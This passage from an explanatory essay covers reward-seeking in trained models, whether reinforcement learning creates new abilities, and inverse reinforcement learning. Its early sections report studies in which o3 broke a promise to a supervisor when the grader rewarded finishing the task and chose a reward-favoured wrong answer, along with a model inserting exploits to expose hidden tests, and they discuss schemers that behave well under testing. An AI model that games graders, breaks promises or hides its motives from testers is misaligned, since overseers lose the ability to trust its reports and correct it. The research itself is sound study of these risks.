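If the tests contain mistakes, a model that does exactly what its developers intended earns less reward than any of these. But real training doesn't fully maximise reward, so Mallen and Shlegeris think the outcome also depends on what the model was like beforehand and on which motives are simplest or quickest to act on. Developers also test models and retrain those they dislike, which can remove open reward-seekers and leave schemers that hide better. We therefore can't predict a model's motives from selection alone. *Clarifying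 the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, adds that that model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives.

*Physics of RL* makes a more specific prediction with a toy model in which reward-seeking competes with task-specific skills. On any one task, the specific skill may well win. But if thinking about the grader gives an advantage on average, and carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do, then training on more varied tasks favours reward-seeking, even if the model being trained rarely thought about graders at first. The kind of varied training that fixed the CoinRun agent could therefore encourage reward-seeking in a language model. The calculation assumes that task skills don't help a reward-seeker, which the essay calls unrealistic. Nobody has yet measured the calculation's main quantities in a real training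 run.

Turner allowed for something like this in 2022, when he wrote that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward on many tasks at once. He had not analysed models pretrained on text. He has since accepted that these models can think about reward from the start, so training may well reinforce those thoughts.

### Evidence from language models

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. To measure this, they changed the belief. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. For one copy, these described a grader that rewards double quotation marks in code and company leaders who want single ones. For the other, the preferences were the other way round. If R is the proportion of programs with double quotation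 marks, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader wants double) − logit R(grader wants single)

where logit means the log-odds. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The opposing preference matters because a model might otherwise assume that its users want whatever the grader wants, and follow the grader in order to please them.

They applied this to four stages in the training of o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, before it had any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and leaders, changed comparatively little. This difference makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

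In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leaders wanted honesty, and 9 per cent of the time when they said the opposite. An early version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. The gap in log-odds grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on whether the documents said honesty would be rewarded.

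The method also detected a difference in models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style preference, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

This is a real problem for the view that language models won't aim at reward. In one transcript, selected as an example, a user asked o3 for a random odd number, while a note in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. Turner defines a reward optimiser by this choice of reward without task completion. But the measurements come from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and they don't show that reward was the model's main or final aim.

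Other evidence also suggests that models take grading into account. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. Anthropic looked for representations of a grader in Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to passages from Anthropic's system card quoted in the discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, suppressing these representations lowered the model's reward in some training environments. The effects were mostly superficial, such as fewer habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and Anthropic saw no large increase in bad behaviour.

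### How to tell whether a model pursues reward

The most direct test is to make the reward and the task conflict, as moving the coin did, and see which the model follows. Describing the conflict in the prompt isn't enough with a capable model. Højmark and colleagues report that some models recognised this as a test and sided with the user because they thought the real grader would reward that. Changing the model's beliefs through training avoids this problem for now, but a future model might notice that someone had planted the belief.

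If a model does follow the grader, researchers still have to find out why. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer high reward for harmful or useless behaviour. A model that wants reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then retrain it. A schemer, which wants influence after training, should refuse, and so should a model that wants what its developers want. To tell those two apart, researchers would need a situation in which the model believes that the grader can no longer affect its future, because a schemer would then have no reason to keep behaving well.

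Evidence from inside the model would also help. If researchers can find where a model represents its grader's preferences, changing that representation should redirect a reward-seeker's behaviour across many unrelated tasks but have little effect on a model that cares about the task. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because the model might be indifferent to reward or might have failed to absorb the belief that the training documents were meant to teach. Højmark and colleagues faced this problem with new models, since they had to revise their documents and training method extensively before they got reliable results. A positive result would apply only to the kinds of task tested, because a model might think about graders constantly when it writes code and hardly ever in conversation.

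## Whether reward creates abilities or brings out existing ones

Language models are a good test of the claim that reward explains abilities, because researchers can compare a model trained with reward to the same model before that training. Researchers disagree about what these comparisons show. Some think reward gives a model abilities it didn't have. Others think reward mostly brings out abilities the model had already learned from text, and they can point to an experiment in which random rewards worked nearly as well as correct ones.

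### Training on checked answers

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A language model gets a problem with a known answer and writes out its reasoning and a final answer. A program gives it a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For coding problems, the checking program runs the model's code on a set of tests. Each action adds one token (a word or part of a word) to the text, so the environment is little more than the problems and the checking program.

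Many of these experiments use a policy-gradient method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the method turns the reward rᵢ of each answer into an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where m is the mean reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

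If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the update strengthens none of them. Like the corridor agent that never reaches the coin, the model has no success to learn from. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns nothing from the problems furthest beyond its ability.

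### One attempt or many

Researchers often measure what a model can do by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each answer to a problem has an independent chance p of being right,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score for a test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves problem A in 20 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. Its pass@1 is 11 per cent, and its pass@256 is 99.7 per cent, because 256 attempts are nearly always enough to solve both. Training then raises A to 90 per cent and lowers B to 0.1 per cent. Pass@1 rises to 45 per cent, but pass@256 falls to 61 per cent, because the model now usually fails to solve B even with 256 attempts.

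Given 5,000 attempts, the model would still have a more than 99 per cent chance of solving B at least once. But with enough attempts, even a program that chose tokens at random would write a correct proof. Pass@256 therefore measures which problems a model can solve with a realistic amount of sampling, and the choice of 256 is somewhat arbitrary.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known evidence that reward creates abilities comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, without first showing it worked solutions. The reward gave equal weight to correct answers and to a format that separated the reasoning from the answer. At each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of over five million answers.

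On AIME 2024, a difficult American school maths competition, the model's accuracy with one answer per problem (pass@1) rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7 per cent, well above the average human competitor's. The model's reasoning also became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. The reward had no term for length or checking, so these changes resemble AlphaZero's discovery of openings that nobody had rewarded.

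But the base model already got 15.6 per cent of its answers right, so the reward had plenty of correct answers to strengthen. The environment mattered too. When the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer late in training, both accuracy and length jumped, although the reward had not changed.

### What the base model could already do

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained on reward. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B for mathematics, and ran similar comparisons on programming and on problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them.

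In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

| Training steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

A base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. For two of the problems, the researchers also calculated that the trained model's answers were among those the base model was most likely to give.

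The decline at large k is less consistent than the lack of improvement. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms for 150 steps, and the model trained with Reinforce++ scored about half a point higher than the base model at pass@256 on all three sets of problems. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved one that its starting model had missed.

A right answer can also come from bad reasoning, especially when a model has many attempts. The researchers read the solutions to some of the hardest problems and found that the base model usually had at least one valid solution. But one solution they print as correct reaches the right answer, 73, only because two arithmetic errors of 100 cancel out. The same solution shows that a model can check its work without reward training, because after calculating a negative number of people, the base model writes that there must be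 an error and starts again.

Models can gain more when they are shown new solutions. Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a later model in the same series as R1-Zero, beat its base model at every k they tried. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary training on reward lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average across five models. They then ran three rounds in which each model trained first on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of its ability, then on reward. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models. The teacher's solutions introduced new ways of reasoning, which the reward could then strengthen.

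Training for longer might also produce new abilities. *ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, argues that it does, and Cai and colleagues cite similar evidence from long, carefully controlled training. The table's 450 steps are few compared with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400. The researcher Nathan Lambert warns in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that academic experiments use far less computing power for this training than the leading companies do. So Yue and colleagues' results are good evidence about short training on a fixed set of problems, but they don't establish a limit on what reward can do.

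### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO, with a different reward in each run, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding only answers that matched an incorrect label raised it by 24.1 points, rewarding answers at random by 21.4, and rewarding only answers in the right format by 13.8. The last three rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

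On these figures, correct rewards improved the model by just 7.7 points more than random rewards did. If we had seen only the run with correct rewards, we might have said that the model improved because the reward favoured right answers. A reward explanation should predict what happens when the reward changes, and this one would have been badly wrong about random rewards.

The effect of random rewards is surprising, because they are as likely to discourage an answer as to encourage it. Shao and colleagues think the training amplified a useful behaviour the model already had, which was writing program code and predicting its output without running it. The model did this in about 65 per cent of its solutions before training and in more than 90 per cent after training on spurious rewards. This model's solutions were more often right when they included code.

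The researchers attribute this to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20 per cent, an update stops raising the probability of a token that starts at 2 per cent once it reaches 2.4 per cent, while a token at 85 per cent can rise to 100 without reaching the limit. Random increases therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write. Interconnects reports that tests without clipping supported this explanation.

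Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with clipping. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and they calculated that its contribution to the update was at least 17 times smaller than that of the rest.

Another possibility is that the model had seen the test questions during pretraining, and that random rewards made it more likely to recall the answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the field, cites an experiment that gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that the model had not seen during pretraining, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026)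 traces the gains from random rewards to particular layers of the network that switch the model towards memorised answers.

Memorisation can't explain every gain from random rewards. Chen and colleagues found that they also helped a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Its accuracy rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent in 100 steps, though training later became unstable. A weaker Qwen model, which might have seen the test questions, gained much less. Chen and colleagues suggest that random rewards do less damage to stronger models.

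Their formula doesn't fully support this. If n answers in a group of G are right, correct rewards give those answers a total push of n(G − n)/G, before dividing by the standard deviation. Random rewards give them an average push of zero. With 14 right answers out of 16, switching from correct to random rewards therefore reduces the average push from 1.75 to zero. The formula explains why a strong model loses less and why its training is steadier, but not why accuracy rises.

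Part of the gain may not require training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same researchers as the original study, reports that an irrelevant-looking prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 per cent over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, understated how well the models did before training. If so, some of the improvement credited to reward only made up for a bad prompt or test procedure.

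*Checking the Checkers* leaves open what caused these gains, because the experiments used different prompts, clipping and models. This seems right. The competing explanations could also each be true of different models, since training could make both a habit of writing code and a memorised answer more likely.

### Changing the starting model

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a much better controlled test in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took versions of one model, OLMo-2-7B, saved at different points in its training on text, and gave each the same kind of training on reward. They generated new arithmetic problems, so the model couldn't have memorised them.

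An early version of the model, trained on 34 billion tokens of text, gained an average of 0.4 points from correct rewards and 0.5 from random ones. After 3,896 billion tokens, the model still solved only 2.5 per cent of problems before training on reward, but correct rewards now raised its accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, and random ones by 4.3. The content of the reward made such a large difference only because the model had already learned a great deal from text.

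The next stage of OLMo's training used a smaller collection of high-quality, task-focused text. Random rewards gave the version from five billion tokens into this stage an average gain of 26.8 points, mostly because four of the eight runs did extremely well. The effect was unreliable across twelve versions from the stage, with average changes ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gaining more than 10.

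The later version gained more even when Mao and colleagues trained both versions on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards. With answers written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With answers written by the later version, they gained 2.9 and 13.7. These differences must lie in what the models had already learned, so the later version's original advantage can't have come only from writing more right answers for the random rewards to strengthen.

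In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled even more closely what a model had learned. They invented arithmetic problems with shuffled symbols, so that Qwen2.5-1.5B couldn't rely on familiar calculations. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. They trained one copy of the model on solutions that always worked forwards, one on solutions that always worked backwards, and one on a random mixture. All three reached about 80 per cent accuracy on problems with two to five steps.

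The researchers then gave all three copies the same reward for solving problems with six to nine steps. None of the copies invented a new strategy. The forwards-only copy levelled off at about 60 per cent and the backwards-only copy at about 50, while the copy that knew both strategies reached at least 95 per cent because it learned to use the one that suited each problem.

This is strong evidence that reward selects among available strategies, but learning when to use each one is arguably a new ability. Suppose a model picks one of two strategies at random and solves a problem only if it picks the right one. Its pass@1 is 50 per cent and its pass@10 is 99.9 per cent. If it then learns to choose correctly every time, pass@10 hardly changes, although the model can now distinguish two kinds of problem. This would count as better sampling on Yue and colleagues' measure. Silver and colleagues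 could reasonably count it as something new, because they define abilities by what an observer can recognise in behaviour.

### Changing the environment or the reward

The choice of problems also affects what a model learns. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that training with reward made a strategy work better on long problems only if the training problems were harder than those the model had already studied.

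The effect of random rewards depends on the training prompts. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) compared training on 100 mathematics prompts with training on 10,000 varied ones. They conclude that a narrow set can improve a model that already tends to give the right answers, while a broad set makes its output more random and damages its abilities. Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens. When the prompt still told the model to solve a maths problem, random rewards raised its accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent. Without that instruction, it never scored above 23 per cent.

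Clay and colleagues report that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach a model behaviour that it had almost no chance of producing before training. They tried to train models to produce a particular film quotation. When they rewarded only the complete quotation, Qwen2-7B, which already produced it about 3.5 per cent of the time, learned after a slow start, but Qwen3-1.7B, which produced it about 0.5 per cent of the time, never did. Their more detailed reward increased as the model's text came closer to the quotation, measured by the number of letters the model would have to change, add or remove.

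So reward can do more than bring out what a model already does. But this reward contains the whole quotation, which is close to rewarding exactly the desired behaviour, the case that Silver and colleagues set aside. Clay and colleagues' detailed reward for a mathematics problem is similarly limited, because it gives credit for five components of the known solution. Neither experiment shows a simple reward producing an ability that its designer hadn't described.

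### Agents that start from nothing

AlphaZero is evidence that reward can create abilities. Its network began with random parameters, so it had no habits from human games for the reward to bring out. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning in games often starts from scratch and can keep improving without an obvious upper limit. They think language is different because there are vastly more possible actions. A model that began by writing random tokens would almost never earn a reward, so it needs to learn from text first. That training then keeps its answers close to the kinds it could already produce.

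Each update in these methods can only use behaviour the agent has already produced, but many updates together can give the agent an ability it practically lacked at the start. Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right 10 per cent of the time. It would solve a ten-step problem about once in ten billion attempts, so it would learn practically nothing from such problems. But it would solve one-step problems often enough to learn from them. If that practice raised its accuracy to 90 per cent a step, it would solve ten-step problems about 35 per cent of the time.

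This depends on an environment with easy problems as well as hard ones. AlphaZero's opponent was always about as good as it was, which had a similar effect. Even two players who move at random finish a game of Go with a winner, so the reward was informative from the beginning. With a fixed list of mathematics problems, the reward may be uninformative at first because every problem may be too hard.

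### A comparison that could settle the dispute

Researchers would have to vary the reward, the environment and the starting model separately to measure how much the reward contributes. They could start with several models whose training data they know completely, including one trained without examples of a chosen skill and one with random parameters. They would then train copies of each on problems that either stay at a fixed difficulty or gradually get harder, using either correct or random rewards. Every copy would generate the same number of answers.

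The final test should use new problems, check the reasoning as well as the answers, and allow the starting models a very large number of attempts. If copies with correct rewards solved problems that their starting model missed in 100,000 attempts, and copies with random rewards didn't, the content of the reward would have been necessary for the new ability. If this happened only when the problems gradually became harder, both the reward and the environment would help explain the ability. And if copies with random parameters learned nothing under any reward, while those trained on text succeeded, the ability would depend partly on what the model had learned before it received any reward.

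## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, much as economists infer what people prefer from what they buy. Researchers know what they rewarded when they train a language model, but they don't know the reward when they watch a commuter or a rat.

How accurate an inferred reward must be depends on its use. An engineer who wants a robot to copy a skilled driver needs only a reward that leads to good driving, but learning what the driver cares about requires the correct reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) mainly concerns the second use.

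### From choices to a reward

We first record what the agent does in each state. Next we assume a behavioural model of how the agent's reward produces its behaviour. Then we search for a reward function that would make the recorded behaviour likely under that model.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem formally in 2000, assumed that the agent acts optimally. Many reward functions pass this test, including one that is zero everywhere, so they looked for the reward under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, write the classical objective as

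max_R min_π [J(π_E, R) − J(π, R)]

where J is the expected return, π_E is the policy of the expert we are watching, and π is a rival policy. The rewards have to stay within some limits, say −1 and 1, because doubling them all would double the margin.

Suppose we watch an agent step from the middle cell of the corridor straight onto the coin. If the coin gives a reward of 1 and nothing else is rewarded, the step is worth 1 and a detour through the left-hand cell is worth 0.81, a margin of 0.19. If every step that misses the coin also carries a penalty of 1, the detour is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 = −1.09, and the margin grows to 2.09. A widest-margin rule selects the reward with the penalty, even though the agent's behaviour is the same in both cases and so gives no evidence for one reward over the other.

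People also make mistakes, and under most rewards a single wrong turn is enough to show that an agent isn't optimal. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, allows for this. In an environment without chance events, it gives a trajectory τ with return G(τ) the probability

P(τ) ∝ exp(G(τ)/T)

where T, the temperature, sets how noisy the agent is. Better trajectories are exponentially more likely. At a temperature of 1, the direct route to the coin is only 1.2 times as likely as the detour, but at 0.1 it is 6.7 times as likely.

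Boltzmann rationality applies the same idea to single actions. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. A Boltzmann-rational agent therefore makes mistakes but doesn't plan for them, whereas a maximum-entropy agent roughly takes its future mistakes into account. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who prefers a slower direct train to a faster route with several changes, because less can go wrong.

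In the simplest version of this search, someone chooses between an apple and a pear a hundred times and takes the apple 73 times. We assume Boltzmann rationality with a temperature of 1, and try different gaps between the rewards for the two fruits. A gap of 1 predicts apples 73 per cent of the time. We infer this gap because it makes the data about 59,000 times as likely as a gap of 0 does, and about 4,300 times as likely as a gap of 2.

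### Different rewards, same behaviour

That answer depended on the temperature, which we assumed. From a choice rate of 73 per cent, we can infer only that the gap divided by the temperature is 1. At a temperature of 2, the gap would be 2. So someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly can behave just like someone with weaker preferences who chooses more carefully.

The scale of the rewards hardly matters for one person, because rescaling them doesn't change the ranking of policies. It matters more when a robot must decide which of two people gets an apple. If both take apples 73 per cent of the time, the robot can't infer from their choices who wants the apple more.

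Potential shaping disguises a reward more thoroughly. We give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and replace the reward for going from s to s′ by action a with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the corridor, let the middle cell have a potential of 5 and the other cells 0, with γ at 0.9. Entering the middle cell from the left now gives a reward of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and taking the coin gives 1 − 5 = −4. The return from the left-hand cell is 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, the same as before, even though anyone who read only the two rewards would think that the agent loved the middle cell and hated the coin.

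The best policy is also the same. From the middle cell, taking the coin is now worth −4 and the detour is worth −4.19, so the margin is still 0.19. Shaping lowers every policy's return from a given cell by that cell's potential, so the differences between policies don't change. An optimal agent, a Boltzmann-rational agent and a maximum-entropy agent would all behave as they did under the original reward, so no amount of observation in this corridor could reveal which reward they had.

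When an action's outcome is random, the rewards for its possible outcomes can also change without affecting behaviour, as long as their average stays the same. Skalse and Abate call this change S′-redistribution. Suppose a robot tries to step right on a slippery floor and is equally likely to land directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each landing. Another gives −1 for landing directly right and 2 for either diagonal. The average is 1 in both cases, so the robot has the same reason to step right.

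### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and Abate work out exactly which rewards each of the three standard behavioural models leaves indistinguishable, assuming that we know the agent's policy perfectly:

| Behavioural model | Changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same | What we can still recover | Errors in the model that keep this intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | The best policies | None |
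| Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies | A wrong temperature |
| Maximum-entropy | Potential shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies | A wrong weight on randomness |

We learn more about a reward from agents that make mistakes. Suppose someone can choose tea, coffee or water. If they always take tea, we can't tell whether they prefer coffee or water. If they take tea 67 per cent of the time, coffee 24 and water 9, we can infer that coffee comes second, and even that the difference in reward between tea and coffee is about the same as between coffee and water. This works only if the rarer choices are mistakes of the kind the model describes.

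The entry for optimal agents also slightly overstates how much we can infer about the reward from their behaviour, because it assumes that an agent with several equally good actions uses all of them. If the agent always chooses the same one, we can't tell from its behaviour that the others are equally good.

So the ambiguity does no harm if we use the inferred reward in the environment where we inferred it. A shaped reward of −4 for the coin is a bad description of the agent, but a robot that maximised it in the same corridor would still behave optimally.

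This guarantee can fail when the environment changes. On a dry floor, where a step right always lands directly to the right, our robot's two rewards are 1 and −1 for the same step. Skalse and Abate use a similar floor to explain their theorem that no standard model guarantees an inferred reward will work under different transition probabilities, however small the difference.

They prove the same for the discount factor. If the potential of the middle cell is 50 instead of 5, entering it from the left gives a reward of 45, going back to the left gives −50, and taking the coin gives −49. With γ at 0.9, the agent still does best by taking the coin. With γ only slightly lower, at 0.89, it does better to walk back and forth for ever and never take the coin, because each round trip from the left-hand cell now has a discounted return of 45 − 0.89 × 50 = 0.5.

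### When the behavioural model is wrong

So far we have assumed that our model of the agent's behaviour is accurate. Skalse (2025), in a thesis also called *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, thinks that nobody will ever have a completely accurate model of human behaviour, except perhaps in very narrow settings, because building one would require answering many of the main questions of psychology.

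The standard models assume that people discount the future by the same factor at every step, but a large body of research suggests that human discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with the value of a reward falling steeply at first and then more gently as the delay grows. The models also ignore people's aversion to risk.

An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can infer the wrong reward. Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.5 must choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1.5 one step later. They take the 1, because the later reward is worth only 0.75 to them now. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.9 will conclude that the later reward is less than about 1.11, and might even think it is less than 1. A robot that relied on this inference could fetch the wrong option when both were available immediately.

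A slightly wrong model can lead to a very wrong reward. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, after removing the effects of shaping, redistribution and scale. At 0 the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 is the largest possible distance. They prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount or in the transition probabilities can produce an error of about 0.5 in the reward, which is roughly the distance between two unrelated rewards.

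Small errors about the policy can be just as harmful. At a temperature of 1, someone who prefers apples to pears by 0.01 will choose the apple 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone who prefers pears by 0.01 will choose it 49.75 per cent of the time. These preferences are opposites, but we would need about 160,000 choices to tell either of them reliably from indifference. Skalse and Abate show that the same problem affects every behavioural model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward. Requiring large rewards doesn't help, because shaping can make the numbers large while the preferences stay tiny.

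If we want only the best policies and not the whole ranking, the Boltzmann model gives the right answer for any agent that takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes, however its mistakes are distributed. But the model gives the wrong answer when an agent repeats the same mistake more often than it acts well, as people sometimes do. For example, we would infer that someone who presses the snooze button every morning and is late for work every day wants to be late.

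I think these theorems are more worrying for someone who wants a guarantee than for someone who wants a useful guess, because they concern the worst case over all possible rewards. A reward of 45 for entering one cell and −49 for taking a coin would be very peculiar, and an algorithm that favoured simple rewards wouldn't infer it. Skalse and Abate accept that assumptions about which rewards are likely can give better results. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the models improved.

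### An agent that wants the opposite

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* why we cannot learn both the reward and a better behavioural model from the same behaviour. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and the planner p turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and stupidity. A pair explains a policy π if p(R) = π.

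For any planner p, we can define an opposite planner −p, which does with each reward what p would do with its negative:

−p(R) = p(−R)

It follows that −p(−R) = p(R). For example, an agent that wants the coin and plans well walks to the coin, and so does an agent that hates the coin and plans as badly as possible. The two would still behave identically if we moved the coin, lengthened the corridor or added a danger to it.

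Armstrong and Mindermann also give a case in which neither explanation involves stupidity. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Two rewards that are exact opposites in this situation could explain her call. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by losing, having judged from his manner that he must have the winning pair.

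Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation of the behaviour doesn't help to identify the reward. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two minus signs, so the shortest programs for the two explanations are nearly the same length.

Preferring simpler explanations can even lead us to choose uninformative ones. One such explanation combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores its reward and always outputs π. Another combines the reward from the triviality proof, which is 1 for doing what π does, with a planner that maximises immediate reward. Any explanation of π contains enough information to compute π, because we can run its planner on its reward. Once a program has π, it needs only a few more lines to construct either of these uninformative explanations,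 so they can never be much longer than the shortest explanation of π.

A realistic account of a person is probably much longer, because it has to record exactly how the person is biased. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to state the size of this effect and why it seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann can't prove that the realistic account is longer, so they call it a conjecture. Their proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since we could invent one in which the true account was a single character. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't make simplicity a reliable guide to the true account either.

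This problem has practical consequences for machines meant to serve people. An advertising system may manipulate someone into buying a product and then infer that they like it. Calling this manipulation means claiming that the advertisement made the person act against their own reward, but the purchases are equally consistent with the person having wanted the product all along. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system unsure which account is right could even gain, by its own measure, from changing people so that they want something easier to provide.

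### More environments, more assumptions

Watching the agent in several environments removes much of the ordinary ambiguity. Seeing the robot once on a dry floor would let us tell apart the two rewards that we couldn't distinguish on the slippery one. Armstrong and Mindermann report a stronger result by Amin and Singh, that if we could watch an optimal agent under every possible set of transition probabilities, only harmless ambiguity would remain. We still couldn't rule out potential shaping if the discount stayed the same, but shaped rewards agree about what to do in all of those environments.

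Experimenters can do some of this with animals. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 study by Yamaguchi and colleagues as an example of biologists using inverse reinforcement learning to understand animal behaviour. Testing whether an inferred reward predicts a rat's route through a changed maze is a much better check than measuring its fit to the original runs, because the empty explanations fit those runs perfectly.

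Observing an agent in new environments doesn't reveal the sign of its reward, because an agent that always minimises its reward behaves the same everywhere as one that maximises the opposite reward. Armstrong and Mindermann say that finding the sign requires "normative assumptions" about what counts as a sensible reward or a nearly rational planner, and that we can't get these from observation alone. People make such assumptions all the time. We all agree that commuters who run for a train want to catch it, though we have no evidence against the theory that they want to miss it and are very bad at doing so. Asking them wouldn't settle it either, unless we assumed that people usually try to tell the truth.

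The assumptions matter little in the commuter example, but they matter more in cases where people disagree about them. Suppose a smoker buys cigarettes every day and says every day that she wants to stop. From the same data, an observer who trusts her purchases will infer that she wants to smoke, while one who trusts her words will infer that she wants to stop and plans badly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions.

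We could also look inside the agent. If Alice were a computer program, we might find that she called because a variable named "card estimate" was above a half, which would suggest that she wanted to win. If she called because "player estimate" was below a half, that would suggest that she wanted to lose. But this helps only if the variables represent what their names describe, so we would have to interpret the program before we could infer the reward from it.

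The remaining option is to restrict the form of the reward. If the reward can depend only on the state and the action, and not on where the agent lands, redistribution alone can't produce a second candidate. If it can be nonzero for only one particular transition, such as stepping from the middle cell onto the coin, shaping is impossible too. Skalse and Abate warn that such restrictions help only if the agent's true reward satisfies them. Restricting the reward to state and action also leaves a gap, because it rules out redistribution and most shaping when each is used alone, but some combinations of the two can still produce another candidate.

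### Rewards written as code

Sapora and colleagues restrict the reward's form differently, by requiring it to be a short Python program. Their method, GRACE, is meant to produce rewards that people can read and check, unlike the neural networks that most recent IRL methods use.

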